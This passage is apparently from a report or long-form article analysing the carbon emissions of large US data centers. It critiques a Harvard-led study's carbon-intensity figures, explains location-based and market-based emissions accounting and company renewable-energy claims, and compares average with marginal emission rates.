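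| Virginia | 21.0 | 535 | 269 | 11.5 | 5.7 |
| Oregon | 11.0 | 440 | 287 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Ohio | 9.0 | 535 | 413 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Iowa | 7.0 | 645 | 417 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Texas | 4.6 | 535 | 333 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Nebraska | 3.5 | 740 | 417 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Arizona | 3.2 | 595 | 319 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Oklahoma | 2.9 | 740 | 396 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Illinois | 2.3 | 535 | 413 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Wyoming | 1.2 | 1,035 | 470 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
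| Ten states | 65.7 | | | 37.3 | 22.1 |

If the remaining 16 TWh has the national average carbon intensity, the total for all 403 sites is about 27.7 Mt, which is 8% above the published figure and 38% below the preprint's. The gap with the published figure is unsurprising because the regional boundaries differ. EPA, for example, puts Virginia and Ohio in different subregions, although both are in PJM.

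The same data make 545 g/kWh implausible as an average for the sites. Only two subregions on the US mainland exceed it, eastern Wisconsin at 634 and the middle Mississippi Valley at 562. The sites use more than half of their electricity in four states, all in subregions at 417 or below.

### Do data centers use unusually dirty power?

In June, Guidi and colleagues reported that the sites' carbon intensity was about 48% above the US average of 370 g/kWh, and that 90% of the sites' electricity demand was in regions above that average. They noticed that this intensity was higher than estimates for all data centers, and suggested that hyperscale sites were concentrated in regions with dirtier electricity.

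If they did use combustion rates, both results came from comparing unlike quantities. The 370 g/kWh they took from the statistics website Our World in Data is an average over all generation. A typical gas plant emits about 420 g/kWh, so on a combustion basis almost any region appears to have dirtier electricity than the country as a whole, even one that gets most of its power from dams and burns only gas for the rest. The preprint has the same flaw in its comparison with France, Spain and the United Kingdom, which it shows as having much cleaner electricity.

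A fair comparison uses the same kind of rate for the data centers and the country. The US average for all generation in 2023 was 348 g/kWh, according to EPA. This is a better benchmark than 370 because it comes from the same database as the preprint's plant data. The published study's 314 g/kWh is about 10% below it, and 8% below the 2024 average. On a combustion basis, the national figure would be roughly 348 / 0.59, or 590 g/kWh. The preprint's 545 would be about 8% below that, so the data centers were slightly cleaner than average by the preprint's figures as well.

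PJM, with 46% of the demand, accounts for most of the drop from 90% to the quarter that Dominici now reports. Its intensity falls from 535 to about 321 g/kWh, below the national average. Texas's main grid, with another 6%, probably falls below the average too, since EPA's figure for most of Texas is 333 g/kWh. Much of the remaining quarter is probably in the Midwest and the Great Plains, where coal plants still supply a large share of the power.

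The published totals therefore do not support the claim that hyperscale data centers run on unusually dirty electricity. They also don't show that the electricity is unusually clean, because the 10% difference is small compared with the uncertainty about which plants serve which sites. If the real fossil share for data centers in PJM were 70% instead of 60%, the sites' average carbon intensity would rise to about 339 g/kWh, close to the national figure.

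### Where the old figures remain

News reports on the published study use 25.7 Mt, including those by the Associated Press, Kobie and the local site Focal News (*Harvard-led study finds largest U.S. data centers emit as much carbon*, 2026). The team's June preprint and its February draft, which put the carbon intensity 52% above average, still give the higher totals. Readers looking for a free version of the paper are likely to find one of these first, and neither includes a notice that the emissions figures have changed. The preprint's state emissions figures are also out of date. Its 11.5 Mt for Virginia would be about 6.7 Mt at 321 g/kWh.

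The team's 2024 preprint on US data centers of all sizes may have the same error. Its totals, 105 Mt for about 193 TWh, imply 544 g/kWh, nearly the same intensity as in June 2026. If it does have the error, its total should be closer to 60 Mt.

### Wyoming, Oregon and other regional differences

A region's carbon intensity depends on how much of its electricity comes from burning fuel, and on how much of that fuel is coal. A region with 70% coal and 30% wind emits about 700 g/kWh, while one with 60% hydropower and 40% gas emits about 170 g/kWh. Replacing coal with gas cuts emissions by more than half, even though the fossil share stays the same.

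CO2 emission rates in EPA's mainland subregions range from 110 g/kWh in upstate New York to 634 in eastern Wisconsin. A 40 MW data center that uses about 0.20 TWh a year would be responsible for about 22,000 metric tons of CO2 at the lower rate and 129,000 at the higher one.

The preprint reports 1,035 g/kWh for Wyoming and 440 for Oregon, the same contrast that Dominici highlights. Those numbers probably cover only plants that burn fuel, which leaves out Oregon's dams. Wyoming's 1,035 is about what coal plants alone emit. Counting the dams lowers Oregon's intensity, and counting any wind or hydropower in Wyoming's territory lowers Wyoming's, so both numbers can fall while the ratio stays above two. EPA's averages give a ratio of only about 1.6, but they cover much larger areas and combine eastern Wyoming with Colorado.

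The correction should affect Oregon's national ranking. In the preprint, Oregon had the second-highest emissions after Virginia. Focal News instead says Virginia, Iowa and Ohio account for about half, apparently of the emissions. That would fit if the published totals include Oregon's hydropower. At 321 g/kWh for Virginia and Ohio and EPA's average rate for Iowa, the three states would emit about 12.5 Mt, or 49% of the published total. A local news summary is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with the explanation based on combustion rates.

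Dominici also writes that a data center's location shapes its climate impact almost as much as what it does. The study can support only the part about location, because the team did not know what individual sites were computing.

### Comparisons with Denmark and with 2018

Dominici compares the 25.7 Mt to the emissions of "a mid-sized country such as Denmark". This is a reasonable rough comparison for CO2 alone, since Denmark emitted somewhat under 30 Mt a year in the early 2020s. Danish farms also emit a lot of methane and nitrous oxide, and including those gases would put Denmark's total well above the data centers' figure.

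The web address of Euronews' *Europe’s data centre boom comes with a Denmark-sized carbon warning* (2026) contains a stronger headline, that US data centers emit more carbon "than all of Denmark". The study's range of 21 to 31 Mt is too wide to show which of the two emits more.

The sites produce a small share of US emissions. In the February draft, Guidi and colleagues put their total of more than 52 Mt at 1.10% of US emissions in 2023. On the same basis, 25.7 Mt is about 0.54%.

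The other common comparison is with the 2018 estimate by Siddik, Shehabi and Marston. Their totals, 10.5 Mt and 22.85 TWh, work out to a carbon intensity of about 460 g/kWh. The new figure of 314 g/kWh is about a third lower, which is why emissions rose only 2.4-fold while electricity use rose 3.6-fold.

By contrast, the June preprint's figure of 545 g/kWh would have meant that hyperscale electricity became 19% more carbon-intensive after 2018. The preprint's central total was 4.2 times the older total.

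Some of the fall in intensity may come from differences in method, since Siddik and his co-authors estimated all greenhouse gases and used a different list of sites. It may also partly reflect where companies built new sites and changes in the power plants that supply the older ones. The two totals are not enough to determine how much each factor contributed.

### What the total leaves out

The 25.7 Mt covers CO2 from power plants on the public grid, with no reduction for clean power that companies have bought. This part of a data center's footprint is relatively well measured. Most of the CO2 data in eGRID come from monitoring at power plants, and EPA estimates the rest from the fuel each plant burns. EPA counts CO2 from biomass as zero because it assumes the vegetation absorbed the same amount while growing. If a power plant sells heat as well as electricity, EPA assigns part of the emissions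 to the heat.

Several other sources of emissions are outside the total:

- Making computer chips and servers, and producing the concrete and steel for the buildings. Companies replace servers much more often than buildings, so the emissions from manufacturing recur.
- Extracting, processing and transporting fuel, including methane leaks from gas wells and pipelines. EPA leaves these out of eGRID, along with the emissions from building power plants.
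- Backup generators at the data centers, which usually burn diesel during tests and power failures, and any gas turbines that supply a site directly.
- Methane and nitrous oxide from power plants. Including them would add only about 0.5%, based on EPA's national averages.

Methane leaks could matter most for the electricity itself. Gas accounts for about 31 TWh of the sites' electricity, and generating it burns roughly 4.8 Mt of methane and emits about 13 Mt of CO2. EPA counts a ton of methane as equal to 28 tons of CO2 over a century, so leaks equal to 1% of the gas burned would add about 1.3 Mt of CO2 equivalent, or 5% of the published total.

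The calculation also seems to leave out losses on power lines. EPA's rates apply to electricity as it leaves the plant, and a little of it turns into heat on the way to the customer. EPA advises users to correct for this by dividing consumption by one minus the share lost, but the preprint doesn't include this step. If 5% were lost, the estimate would rise from 25.7 to about 27.1 Mt. The correction may be smaller for large data centers, because many of them connect to high-voltage lines, where losses are lower.

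Estimating health effects would require a different kind of study. Power plants also emit nitrogen oxides and sulfur dioxide. Both contribute to fine particles, and nitrogen oxides also contribute to smog. At EPA's national average rates, generating 82 TWh produces about 17,000 metric tons of nitrogen oxides and 13,000 of sulfur dioxide. A ton of CO2 has the same effect on the climate wherever a plant emits it, but the harm from the other pollutants depends on the wind and on how many people live nearby. To estimate illness and deaths, the team would have to model how pollution spreads from each plant. It would also need to identify which plants run for the data centers more precisely than an annual regional average allows.

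## Companies' renewable energy claims and the local grid

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta all report that they match 100% of their yearly electricity use with renewable or other clean energy. The Harvard-led study assigns 54% of the electricity at its 403 sites to fossil fuels. Both figures can be right because the accounting rules differ. The companies compare a year's purchases with a year's consumption. Guidi and colleagues leave purchase contracts out of a site's power mix unless someone can verify that the purchased power matches the timing of the site's use.

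### Two accounting methods and two kinds of purchase

All four companies follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of accounting rules from the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. The Protocol's name for emissions from purchased electricity is "Scope 2", and companies calculate them in two ways:

location-based emissions = electricity used × average carbon intensity of the local grid

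market-based emissions = electricity not covered by clean-power contracts × carbon intensity of the remaining supply

The second formula is slightly simplified. It assumes that the contracts are for sources such as wind and solar, which count as zero.

A power purchase agreement (PPA) is a long-term contract to buy a power project's output. Many PPAs never deliver electricity to the buyer. Instead, the developer sells the power on its local market, and one party pays the other the difference between the market price and an agreed price. If the agreed price is $40 per megawatt-hour, the buyer pays the developer $10 per megawatt-hour when the market price is $30 and receives $10 when it is $50. This gives the developer a steady income, which makes it easier to borrow money for construction.

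A renewable energy certificate (REC) is a tradable claim to one megawatt-hour of renewable generation. A company uses the claim by retiring the certificate, so that nobody can sell it again. Power purchase agreements (PPAs) usually include the certificates. Companies can also buy "unbundled" certificates, which come without the electricity, often from wind farms that have been running for years.

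### A Virginia data center and a Texas solar farm

Suppose a data center in Virginia uses 1 TWh a year, about five times as much as the average site in the study. At PJM's average of about 321 g/kWh, its location-based emissions would be about 321,000 metric tons a year.

The owner signs a power purchase agreement for a new solar farm in Texas. If the farm averages 25% of its maximum output, it needs a capacity of about 460 MW to generate 1 TWh a year, which earns a million renewable energy certificates. The owner retires them, and the data center's market-based emissions fall to zero.

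Almost none of the solar power could reach Virginia, because the main Texas grid has only a few small links to its neighbors. PJM's plants burn as much fuel as they would without the contract. Any cut in emissions happens in Texas, where gas or coal plants can run less while the sun shines.

The farm also doesn't generate electricity during all the hours when the data center uses it. The data center draws about 114 MW day and night. In a simplified case, the farm generates 274 MW for ten hours every day and nothing for the other fourteen. The data center can use only 114 MW of that at a time, so the farm would cover just 42% of the site's consumption on an hourly basis, even if it were in PJM.

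| Accounting rule | Solar power that counts (TWh) | Emissions (metric tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Location-based | 0 | 321,000 |
| Market-based, matched over a year | 1.00 | 0 |
| Matched hourly on the same grid, farm in Texas | 0 | 321,000 |
| Matched hourly on the same grid, farm in PJM | 0.42 | 187,000 |

Microsoft's data centers around Boydton, Virginia, used 3.1 TWh of electricity in the year to June 2025, according to the company's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026). At the average emission rate of PJM, the regional grid, that is about 1.0 Mt of CO2. Yet Microsoft's market-based emissions from electricity across North America were 1,232 tons. Its location-based figure for the continent was 6.27 Mt, about 5,000 times as much.

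### What the four companies report

The figures below cover the companies' worldwide operations, including offices and, for Amazon, warehouses. They are in CO2 equivalent, but almost all of the emissions are CO2.

| Company | Period | Electricity (TWh) | Location-based (Mt) | Market-based (Mt) | Matched over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2025 | about 65 (estimate) | 21.8 | 3.7 | 100% |
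| Google | 2025 | 43.6 | 15.1 | 2.8 | 100% |
| Microsoft | July 2024 to June 2025 | 37.0 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 100% |
| Meta | 2024 | about 18 (estimate) | 6.0 | 0.001 | 100% |

The figure for Google's emissions comes from Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The figure for its total electricity use comes from New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* (2026). Data centers account for more than 97% of that electricity use.

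Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* on Amazon's emissions gives the market-based total in its main table and the location-based total, which is nearly six times as high, in a footnote. It doesn't include Amazon's total electricity use. The estimate of 65 TWh is based on the assumption that Amazon's power has about the same carbon intensity as Google's and Microsoft's, which work out to 347 and 325 g/kWh respectively.

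Meta's *Independent Accountants Review Report* (2025) gives the company's 2024 emissions, and the estimate of its electricity use relies on the same assumption as the estimate for Amazon. *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (Clancy, 2026) reports that Meta's electricity use rose 35% in 2025, which would bring it to perhaps 24 TWh, and that its emissions from electricity rose almost 38%. If the 38% increase refers to location-based emissions, they reached about 8.2 Mt.

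Clancy also puts Meta's total 2025 emissions, including those of its suppliers, at 21.7 Mt location-based and 11.9 Mt after contracts. These totals aren't comparable with the figures in the table, which cover only electricity. Most of the emissions that remain after contracts come from goods, buildings and equipment, which a clean-power contract for Meta's own electricity doesn't cover.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft together report emissions of 49 Mt when counted by location and 9.3 Mt when counted by contract, which is 81% less. Accountants have reviewed the totals, but only with "limited assurance", a much lighter check than a full audit. They check whether the company followed the stated rules, not whether its purchases lowered emissions.

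Microsoft's location-based figures also provide an outside check on the Harvard-led study. The company used 20.9 TWh in North America, which puts its average emissions there at 300 g/kWh, within 5% of the 314 g/kWh implied by the published study and far below the June preprint's 545. Microsoft's fiscal year overlaps with the study period by ten months. Both calculations use EPA's power plant data, but Microsoft applies EPA's regional averages to its own consumption records, so its result does not depend on the team's load coefficient or territories.

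### How 54% fossil and 100% renewable fit together

A company that uses 10 TWh a year at sites with the study's average electricity mix would get 5.4 TWh from fossil plants, 2.1 TWh from nuclear plants and 2.5 TWh from renewable sources. It could report 100% renewable electricity by buying only 7.5 TWh of wind and solar power, because it can count the 2.5 TWh of renewable power already on the local grids. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all count some grid power this way. Microsoft's contracts covered 34.5 TWh, or 93% of its consumption, and the grid's renewable share made up the other 7%.

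Under the location-based method, a company gets almost no credit for the renewable energy it pays for. PJM's plants generate roughly 800 TWh a year. If a company finances a solar farm there that replaces 1 TWh of fossil power, the territory's fossil share falls by about an eighth of a percentage point. Every customer shares that improvement equally, including those who paid nothing. If the farm is in Texas, the fossil share assigned to a site in Virginia doesn't change.

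The yearly renewable percentage doesn't reflect air pollution near the data center. Gas plants in PJM still run at night to meet demand there, and people downwind breathe their pollution. A solar farm in Texas can offset the CO2 from those plants, but it doesn't reduce the other pollution they release into the air in Virginia.

The two measures can diverge widely when new gas plants are built for a data center. *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%* (Harder, 2026) reports that the Louisiana utility Entergy is pursuing seven gas-fired units, totaling more than 5,200 MW, to serve Meta's data centers. If the units averaged 60% of capacity and emitted 400 g/kWh, they would generate about 27 TWh and emit 11 Mt a year. Under yearly matching, Meta could buy 27 TWh of clean power elsewhere and still report 100% clean power.

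Gas that a company burns in its own turbines is treated differently. It belongs to Scope 1, direct emissions, which electricity certificates don't reduce.

### Counting the same wind farm twice

Combining the two methods can also leave some emissions unreported. For example, a grid that generates 1 TWh from solar and 9 TWh from gas at 420 g/kWh emits 3.78 Mt, an average of 378 g/kWh. One company buys all the solar certificates to cover its 1 TWh of consumption and reports zero emissions. If the other customers apply the grid average to their 9 TWh, they report 3.40 Mt, which leaves 0.38 Mt unreported.

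The remedy is a residual mix, an average emissions rate that excludes electricity whose certificates someone has already claimed. In this example it is 420 g/kWh, which raises the other customers' total to the full 3.78 Mt. Comprehensive residual mixes are published for Europe, but Ernst & Young warn in the letter on Alphabet that the lack of such figures elsewhere may lead to double counting. Amazon uses a US residual mix that excludes only sales certified under the Green-e program, while Microsoft uses ordinary grid averages in the United States.

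Anyone who subtracts a company's renewable energy contracts from the study's total would also have to remove those wind and solar farms from the electricity mix assigned to all other customers. Otherwise, the farms' output would be counted twice, once for the company and once in the grid average.

### Does the purchase add new generation?

Buying clean power lowers emissions only if it leads to generation that would not otherwise have existed. Unbundled certificates from old wind farms are unlikely to do this. For example, a farm that sells its electricity for $30 per megawatt-hour and each certificate for $3 would run without the extra $3, because the wind is free and the turbines are already built.

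In its latest accounts, for the year to June 2024, Microsoft reported 100% renewable electricity and market-based emissions of 0.26 Mt. Its direct sources (long-term contracts, its own panels and the renewable share of the grid) supplied 78% of its consumption. Short-term certificates must have covered at least the other 22%, or about 6.6 TWh, to bring the reported share to 100%.

Microsoft stopped buying short-term renewable energy certificates in February 2025 and left them out of its accounts for that entire fiscal year. Its market-based emissions rose tenfold, to 2.71 Mt, while its location-based emissions rose by 21%, slightly less than its electricity use. Most of the market-based increase therefore came from the accounting change rather than from power plants burning more fuel. Three quarters of the new market-based total was in Asia, while the North American figure stayed close to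 zero. By then, Microsoft's renewable energy claim for its US sites no longer depended on short-term certificates.

In *Responsibly building the AI future*, the foreword to Microsoft's sustainability report, Smith and Nakagawa (2026) call the old certificates "non-additional" and say the company would rather pay for new power. They write that long-term contracts provided more than 90% of the renewable energy behind the 2025 target, generally for new projects that needed Microsoft's money. Critics had long objected to certificates from existing plants (S&P Global, 2026), and Microsoft largely concedes their point by changing its policy.

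Amazon still buys unbundled certificates to make up the difference when its renewable projects generate less than forecast, according to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* on its renewable energy claim. The report does not give the amount, so the effect on Amazon's claim of 100% renewable energy could be trivial or substantial.

Long-term contracts are more likely to add new power, because a developer may be unable to get a loan without a guaranteed buyer. But a contract for a new project doesn't prove that the buyer caused it, since another company might have signed instead. Clancy reports that Meta's executives blame slow clean energy growth on long queues for permits and grid connections. If only ten projects can connect and fifteen buyers want them, an additional buyer may just take a project from someone else. Strong demand could still raise prices and lead developers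 to plan more projects over several years, so contracts probably add more power in the long run than in the first year.

The case that a company's purchase adds clean power is stronger for projects that few other buyers would support. Google has agreed to help restart a damaged nuclear plant in Iowa and has broken ground on a small reactor project in Tennessee, according to Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* (2026). Such projects are expensive and risky, so a willing buyer is harder to replace than a customer for Texas solar power.

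### Capacity under contract and capacity in operation

Companies often advertise contracted capacity, much of which does not exist yet. Trellis' *Amazon stays stubborn on net zero pledge* puts Amazon's contracts at 42 gigawatts (GW) in more than 712 projects. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* lists more than 35 GW, including over 12 GW signed in 2025, and warns that projects may change or end early. Meta has contracted more than 30 GW, but Harder reports that less than half is generating. About half of Microsoft's contracted capacity is still in planning, according to S&P Global.

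*Built at any cost*, Computing's critical review of the companies' 2024 figures, argues that nobody can tell how much of Microsoft's 100% renewable energy claim reflects operating plants, because the company doesn't say how much capacity is running. It cites estimates of 19 GW in operation out of 40 GW contracted.

In its newer data, Microsoft reports matching 34.5 TWh of electricity use with renewable energy. Generating that much would take about 13 GW of wind and solar farms running at 30% of capacity on average, so 19 GW would be enough. However, Microsoft's rules allow a project's certificates to be "replaced" by others, so some of the certificates it retires may come from different plants. If electricity use keeps rising by a quarter or a third a year and the unbuilt projects are finished late, the companies will have to buy more short-term certificates or report less than 100% renewable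 electricity.

### Is the power on the same grid?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft calculate their renewable energy percentages from worldwide totals. A company that uses 5 TWh in the United States and 5 TWh in Asia could therefore buy 8 TWh of renewable power in the United States and 2 TWh in Asia and report 100%. Amazon aims to buy renewable power on the grids where it uses electricity but sometimes buys elsewhere.

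Google and Microsoft can match all their electricity use with renewable energy and still have market-based emissions of almost 3 Mt each, because the emissions calculation is stricter about location. It only counts certificates from the market where the company used the power. A surplus of certificates in the United States can raise a company's worldwide matching percentage but can't cancel its emissions in Singapore.

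Microsoft's figures suggest that its contracts exceeded its consumption in at least one region outside Asia. Its contracts fell only 2.5 TWh short of its total consumption worldwide, but in Asia alone they left about 3.6 TWh uncovered. The Asian estimate is based on Microsoft's market-based emissions there of 2.05 Mt and an average of 572 g/kWh for its electricity in the region.

At Google, contracts cut reported emissions by 93% in North America, from 11.67 to 0.78 Mt, but by only 16% in Asia-Pacific, from 2.25 to 1.88 Mt. The worldwide calculation is therefore less of a problem for American data centers than it first appears, since both companies buy heavily in North America. But the continent has many separate grids, and a North American total doesn't show whether a solar farm is on the same grid as the data center.

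### Is it produced in the same hours?

All four 100% figures are calculated over a year. Meta describes its goal as matching its "annual electricity use". The letter on Alphabet defines Google's 100% as a year's renewable purchases and grid power divided by a year's consumption, although New Project Media write that it is hourly.

Google also measures the share of its electricity that is matched by carbon-free sources on the same grid in the same hour. That share was 66% in 2024, and ESG Dive reports that it was nearly unchanged in 2025, even though electricity demand rose by 37%. About a third of Google's electricity therefore had no such match in a year for which the company correctly reported 100%.

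The two percentages also count different things. Carbon-free energy includes nuclear power, and Google's measure gives credit for clean power already on the local grid. If the solar farm were in PJM, contracts would cover 42% of the Virginia site's electricity. Nuclear and renewable plants supply about 40% of PJM's power, so they would provide 40% of the remaining 58%, or another 23%, bringing the site's score to about 65%.

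Google's 66% is still well above the 46% carbon-free share that the study assigns to the 403 sites. The share for Google's American sites may be even higher, because the worldwide average includes Asia-Pacific, where it is only 13%, according to S&P Global (2026). Leaving out contracts therefore probably makes some companies' sites look dirtier than they would under an hourly, local rule. If Google's sites used a quarter of the 82 TWh and had a fossil share of 34%, the average fossil share for all 403 sites would fall from 54% to about 49%. The drop would be smaller if the grid mix for those territories already included the contracted plants, because the other data centers would then lose their share of that power.

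### Three ways to judge a purchase

Supporters of yearly matching can argue that it lets companies buy more clean electricity for the same money. A company can buy from the windiest or sunniest places, and an accountant can check its purchases against electricity bills and certificates. To serve the Virginia site around the clock, a solar farm in PJM would need batteries that deliver about 1,600 megawatt-hours every night. Even with ten hours of sun every day, the farm would need to generate 10% more electricity to make up for battery losses, assuming the batteries lose 15% of what they store. At an illustrative $200 per kilowatt-hour, the batteries would cost $320 million. If solar farms cost $1.2 million per megawatt, the same money would buy another 267 MW of panels, which could generate 0.58 TWh a year. While gas plants on the grid still run at noon, the extra panels could cut emissions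 more than the batteries would.

The argument for yearly matching weakens as solar power spreads. Once a region has more solar power at midday than it can use, grid operators turn some of it off, and a new solar farm mostly displaces power from existing panels. Under yearly matching, a megawatt-hour at a sunny noon still counts the same as one on a windless winter night.

Hourly local matching gives companies a reason to pay for batteries, wind farms, geothermal plants or reactors that can supply power at difficult hours, such as 3 a.m. A large early customer may also help make these technologies cheaper. Of the three measures, this one is closest to what most people would understand by a data center that "runs on" clean power. But it can lead companies to spend a lot on covering the last few hours at their own sites when the same money could cut more emissions elsewhere. It also doesn't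 show whether the power comes from new plants, so a company could reach 100% by buying from an old nuclear plant nearby.

The third approach compares the emissions a purchase avoids with those the data center causes. It uses marginal emissions rates, the change in emissions caused by one more or one less unit of electricity. Suppose gas plants that emit 420 g/kWh respond to changes in supply and demand in both Virginia and Texas. The data center's 1 TWh a year then adds 420,000 tons and the solar farm's 1 TWh avoids the same amount, so the net effect is zero even though the grids are different. If the farm replaced coal power at 1,000 g/kWh instead, 0.42 TWh would be enough to offset the data center's emissions. This method directs money to the dirtiest grids, where it avoids the most emissions.

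An estimate of avoided emissions depends most heavily on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. If the Texas solar farm would have been built anyway, it avoids no emissions. If a fifth of its output only displaces other solar power, it avoids 336,000 tons instead of 420,000.

Google says its clean energy purchases and efficiency improvements avoided 58 Mt of emissions in 2025, compared with taking no action. According to Trellis, the company also claims that its footprint would otherwise have been five times as large. But the gap between Google's location-based and market-based emissions is 12.3 Mt, about a fifth of the 58 Mt. Much of the rest must come from assumptions about how inefficient its computers would have been, so the total is poor evidence for the effect of the clean energy purchases.

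Avoided emissions are the right measure of a company's effect on the climate, provided that the new generation would not have been built otherwise. Hourly local matching is better for describing a site's power supply. A claim of 100% renewable energy on a yearly basis shows that a company has bought a lot of clean energy, but it doesn't by itself establish the company's effect on the climate or what power its sites use.

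### The revision of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol

The Protocol's current rules allow a company to use yearly certificates in its market-based total. In October 2025, the organization opened a public consultation on stricter rules, which would require certificates to match consumption by the hour and come from generation that could be delivered to the customer's grid. Trellis still described the hourly rule as a proposed change in its account of Google's report, published at the end of June 2026. The companies' latest figures all follow the existing rules.

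Under the proposal, the Texas solar farm would no longer reduce the Virginia site's market-based emissions, which would return to roughly 321,000 tons. If the same farm were in PJM, it would reduce them to about 187,000 tons. A company would still report its location-based emissions, so readers could still see the effect of its contracts.

Google has moved furthest toward the proposed rule. It aims to run on carbon-free energy every hour on every grid by 2030, and in 2025 it began using granular certificates, which record the hour of generation as well as the amount. Supply is limited, and Kate Brandt, the company's chief sustainability officer, told Trellis that the new market would take time to grow.

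In 2022, Amazon and Meta helped found the Emissions First Partnership, which wants companies to judge purchases by the emissions they avoid. Both still use yearly matching for their 100% claims. Amazon has set a 2030 target for the carbon intensity of its electricity, while Meta is reconsidering the 2030 deadline for its broader net-zero goal, Clancy reports. Microsoft has tightened its claim by excluding short-term certificates, but it still matches over a full year. The exclusion addresses whether its purchases support new projects, but not whether the power arrives in the hours when its data centers need it.

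## Average and marginal emissions: what extra demand causes

The published total of 25.7 Mt is the 403 sites' share of emissions that power plants have already produced. It doesn't measure how much lower US emissions would be if the sites didn't exist, though many readers will take it that way. Edwards, for example, writes that the data centers "emitted" the 25.7 Mt, which suggests that none of those emissions would have occurred without them.

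Attributional accounting divides up existing emissions. Consequential accounting estimates how a decision, such as opening a data center, changes emissions. The two methods can give very different results for the same building. Suppose that a region's nuclear plants generate 9 TWh a year and its gas plants generate 1 TWh at 420 g/kWh. The regional average is 42 g/kWh, so attributional accounting assigns 21,000 metric tons to a data center that uses 0.5 TWh. If the data center closed, the nuclear plants would keep running, because they cost little to run once built, and the gas plants would burn less. Emissions would fall by 210,000 metric tons, ten times the attributional figure.

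The attributional shares add up to the region's actual emissions. All the customers together use 10 TWh, which at the average rate of 42 g/kWh gives 0.42 Mt, exactly what the gas plants emitted. Assigning every customer 420 g/kWh would give 4.2 Mt, ten times the actual total. The higher rate is therefore useless for dividing a total among customers. The average is still a poor guide to how much one more building would change emissions.

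Guidi and colleagues acknowledge this in the June preprint, writing that decisions about when or where to operate a new data center should rest on consequential methods, which they leave for future research. This limits what a company can conclude from the study's regional comparisons, such as Dominici's contrast between Wyoming and Oregon. If the dams on the Columbia River already sell all the electricity they can generate, some other plant in the West has to supply a new data center in Oregon, and that plant may well burn gas. The difference in emissions between building in the two states could therefore be much smaller than the difference between their averages.

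### Short-run rates: which plant turns up

Consequential accounting needs a marginal emissions rate. The short-run rate is that of the existing power plant that raises its output to meet extra demand, assuming no plants are built or retired. PJM's *Emissions* page defines marginal emissions as those caused by producing the last megawatt of energy on the system.

Grid operators generally use the cheapest plants first. Wind, solar and nuclear plants cost little to run, so they usually run whether or not demand rises. The marginal unit is the plant that supplies the last megawatt, and its price sets the market price. PJM identifies this plant every five minutes. When a transmission line is full, cheap plants on one side can't serve extra demand on the other, so there is another marginal unit. PJM averages the emission rates of all the marginal units in each interval, then averages those results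 over the month.

PJM also publishes five-minute rates for individual points on its network. Using them could partly address Yury Dvorkin's objection that the study ignores limits on transmission lines, since the rate at a point in Virginia can reflect which lines are full at the time.

PJM's *2018–2022 CO2, SO2 and NOX Emission Rates* (2023) lists the fuels of the marginal units. In 2022, gas plants made up about 75% of them, wind farms 11% and coal plants 10%. Nuclear plants made up only 0.4%, although they generate about a third of PJM's electricity. Wind farms can be marginal when their turbines could produce more than the local lines can carry. Extra demand nearby then lets them generate more, with no extra emissions.

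### Long-run rates: which plants companies build or keep

A data center may operate for decades, and the set of power plants changes over that time. Developers build some plants because demand has grown, and owners keep others open past their planned closing dates. The dataset *Long-run Marginal Emission Rates for Electricity* includes these effects. It comes from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), a US government laboratory that the Department of Energy renamed in December 2025.

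A long-run rate comes from comparing two versions of the future grid:

long-run rate = (emissions with extra demand − emissions without it) / extra demand

The long-run rate can be lower than the short-run rate, because extra demand may lead a developer to build a wind farm. It can also be higher if the demand keeps a coal plant open, because the rate for that plant's electricity is about 1,000 g/kWh.

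The slower new power supply is built, the longer the short-run rate remains a reasonable guide. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, in its introduction to a September 2026 study of the region's power supply, describes the first rapid growth in demand across PJM in nearly twenty years, along with plant retirements and slow additions of new supply. Under those conditions, existing plants have to meet much of the new demand for several years.

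### One terawatt-hour of new demand in PJM

Suppose a new data center in PJM uses 1 TWh a year, or 114 MW around the clock. The first three rows of the table use PJM's own emission rates for 2022, converted from pounds per megawatt-hour. On-peak hours are 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. on working days, a little under half the year.

| Rate | g/kWh | CO2 per year (Mt) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all PJM generation | 368 | 0.37 |
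| Short-run marginal, off-peak hours | 443 | 0.44 |
| Short-run marginal, on-peak hours | 472 | 0.47 |
| Long-run illustration: 40% wind and solar, 60% gas | 252 | 0.25 |
| Long-run illustration: 40% wind and solar, 45% gas, 15% coal | 339 | 0.34 |

A site with constant demand falls between the two short-run rows, at about 0.46 Mt. That is 24% more than the average rate gives.

The last two rows are rougher estimates, based on a national mix from *Data Center Power Play* (Clemmer, Chavez and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for clean energy. The report projects that under current policies, gas and coal plants will generate just over 60% of the power for new data centers by 2035, and wind and solar farms nearly 40%. The two rows split the fossil share differently between gas and coal, using the same emission rates as earlier (420 and 1,000 g/kWh).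 PJM's mix of new plants could be quite different. If companies built only gas plants there, the answer would be 0.42 Mt, and if they built only wind and solar farms with enough batteries, it would be close to zero.

The 2022 figures are also somewhat old. AEP Energy's *Bi-Annual Environmental Disclosure Statement* (2026) puts PJM's average for 2025 at about 350 g/kWh. Marginal rates can change faster than the average. Between 2018 and 2022, coal's share of the marginal units fell from 27% to 10%, and the mean of PJM's monthly on-peak marginal rates fell from about 606 to 468 g/kWh. Within 2022, the on-peak rate ranged from 405 g/kWh in April to 559 in July, so a company that moved some on-peak computing from July to April would have cut the emissions from that work by more than a quarter.

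Applying the same rates to all 82 TWh gives about 37 Mt with the short-run rate and 21 to 28 Mt with the two long-run mixes. The study's 25.7 Mt falls within the long-run range, but this is partly coincidence, because its method includes no forecast of what companies will build. The short-run rate is also unsuitable for a change this large. The 403 sites draw about 9,400 MW on average, and removing that much demand would change which plants are marginal.

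### What new demand has brought about so far

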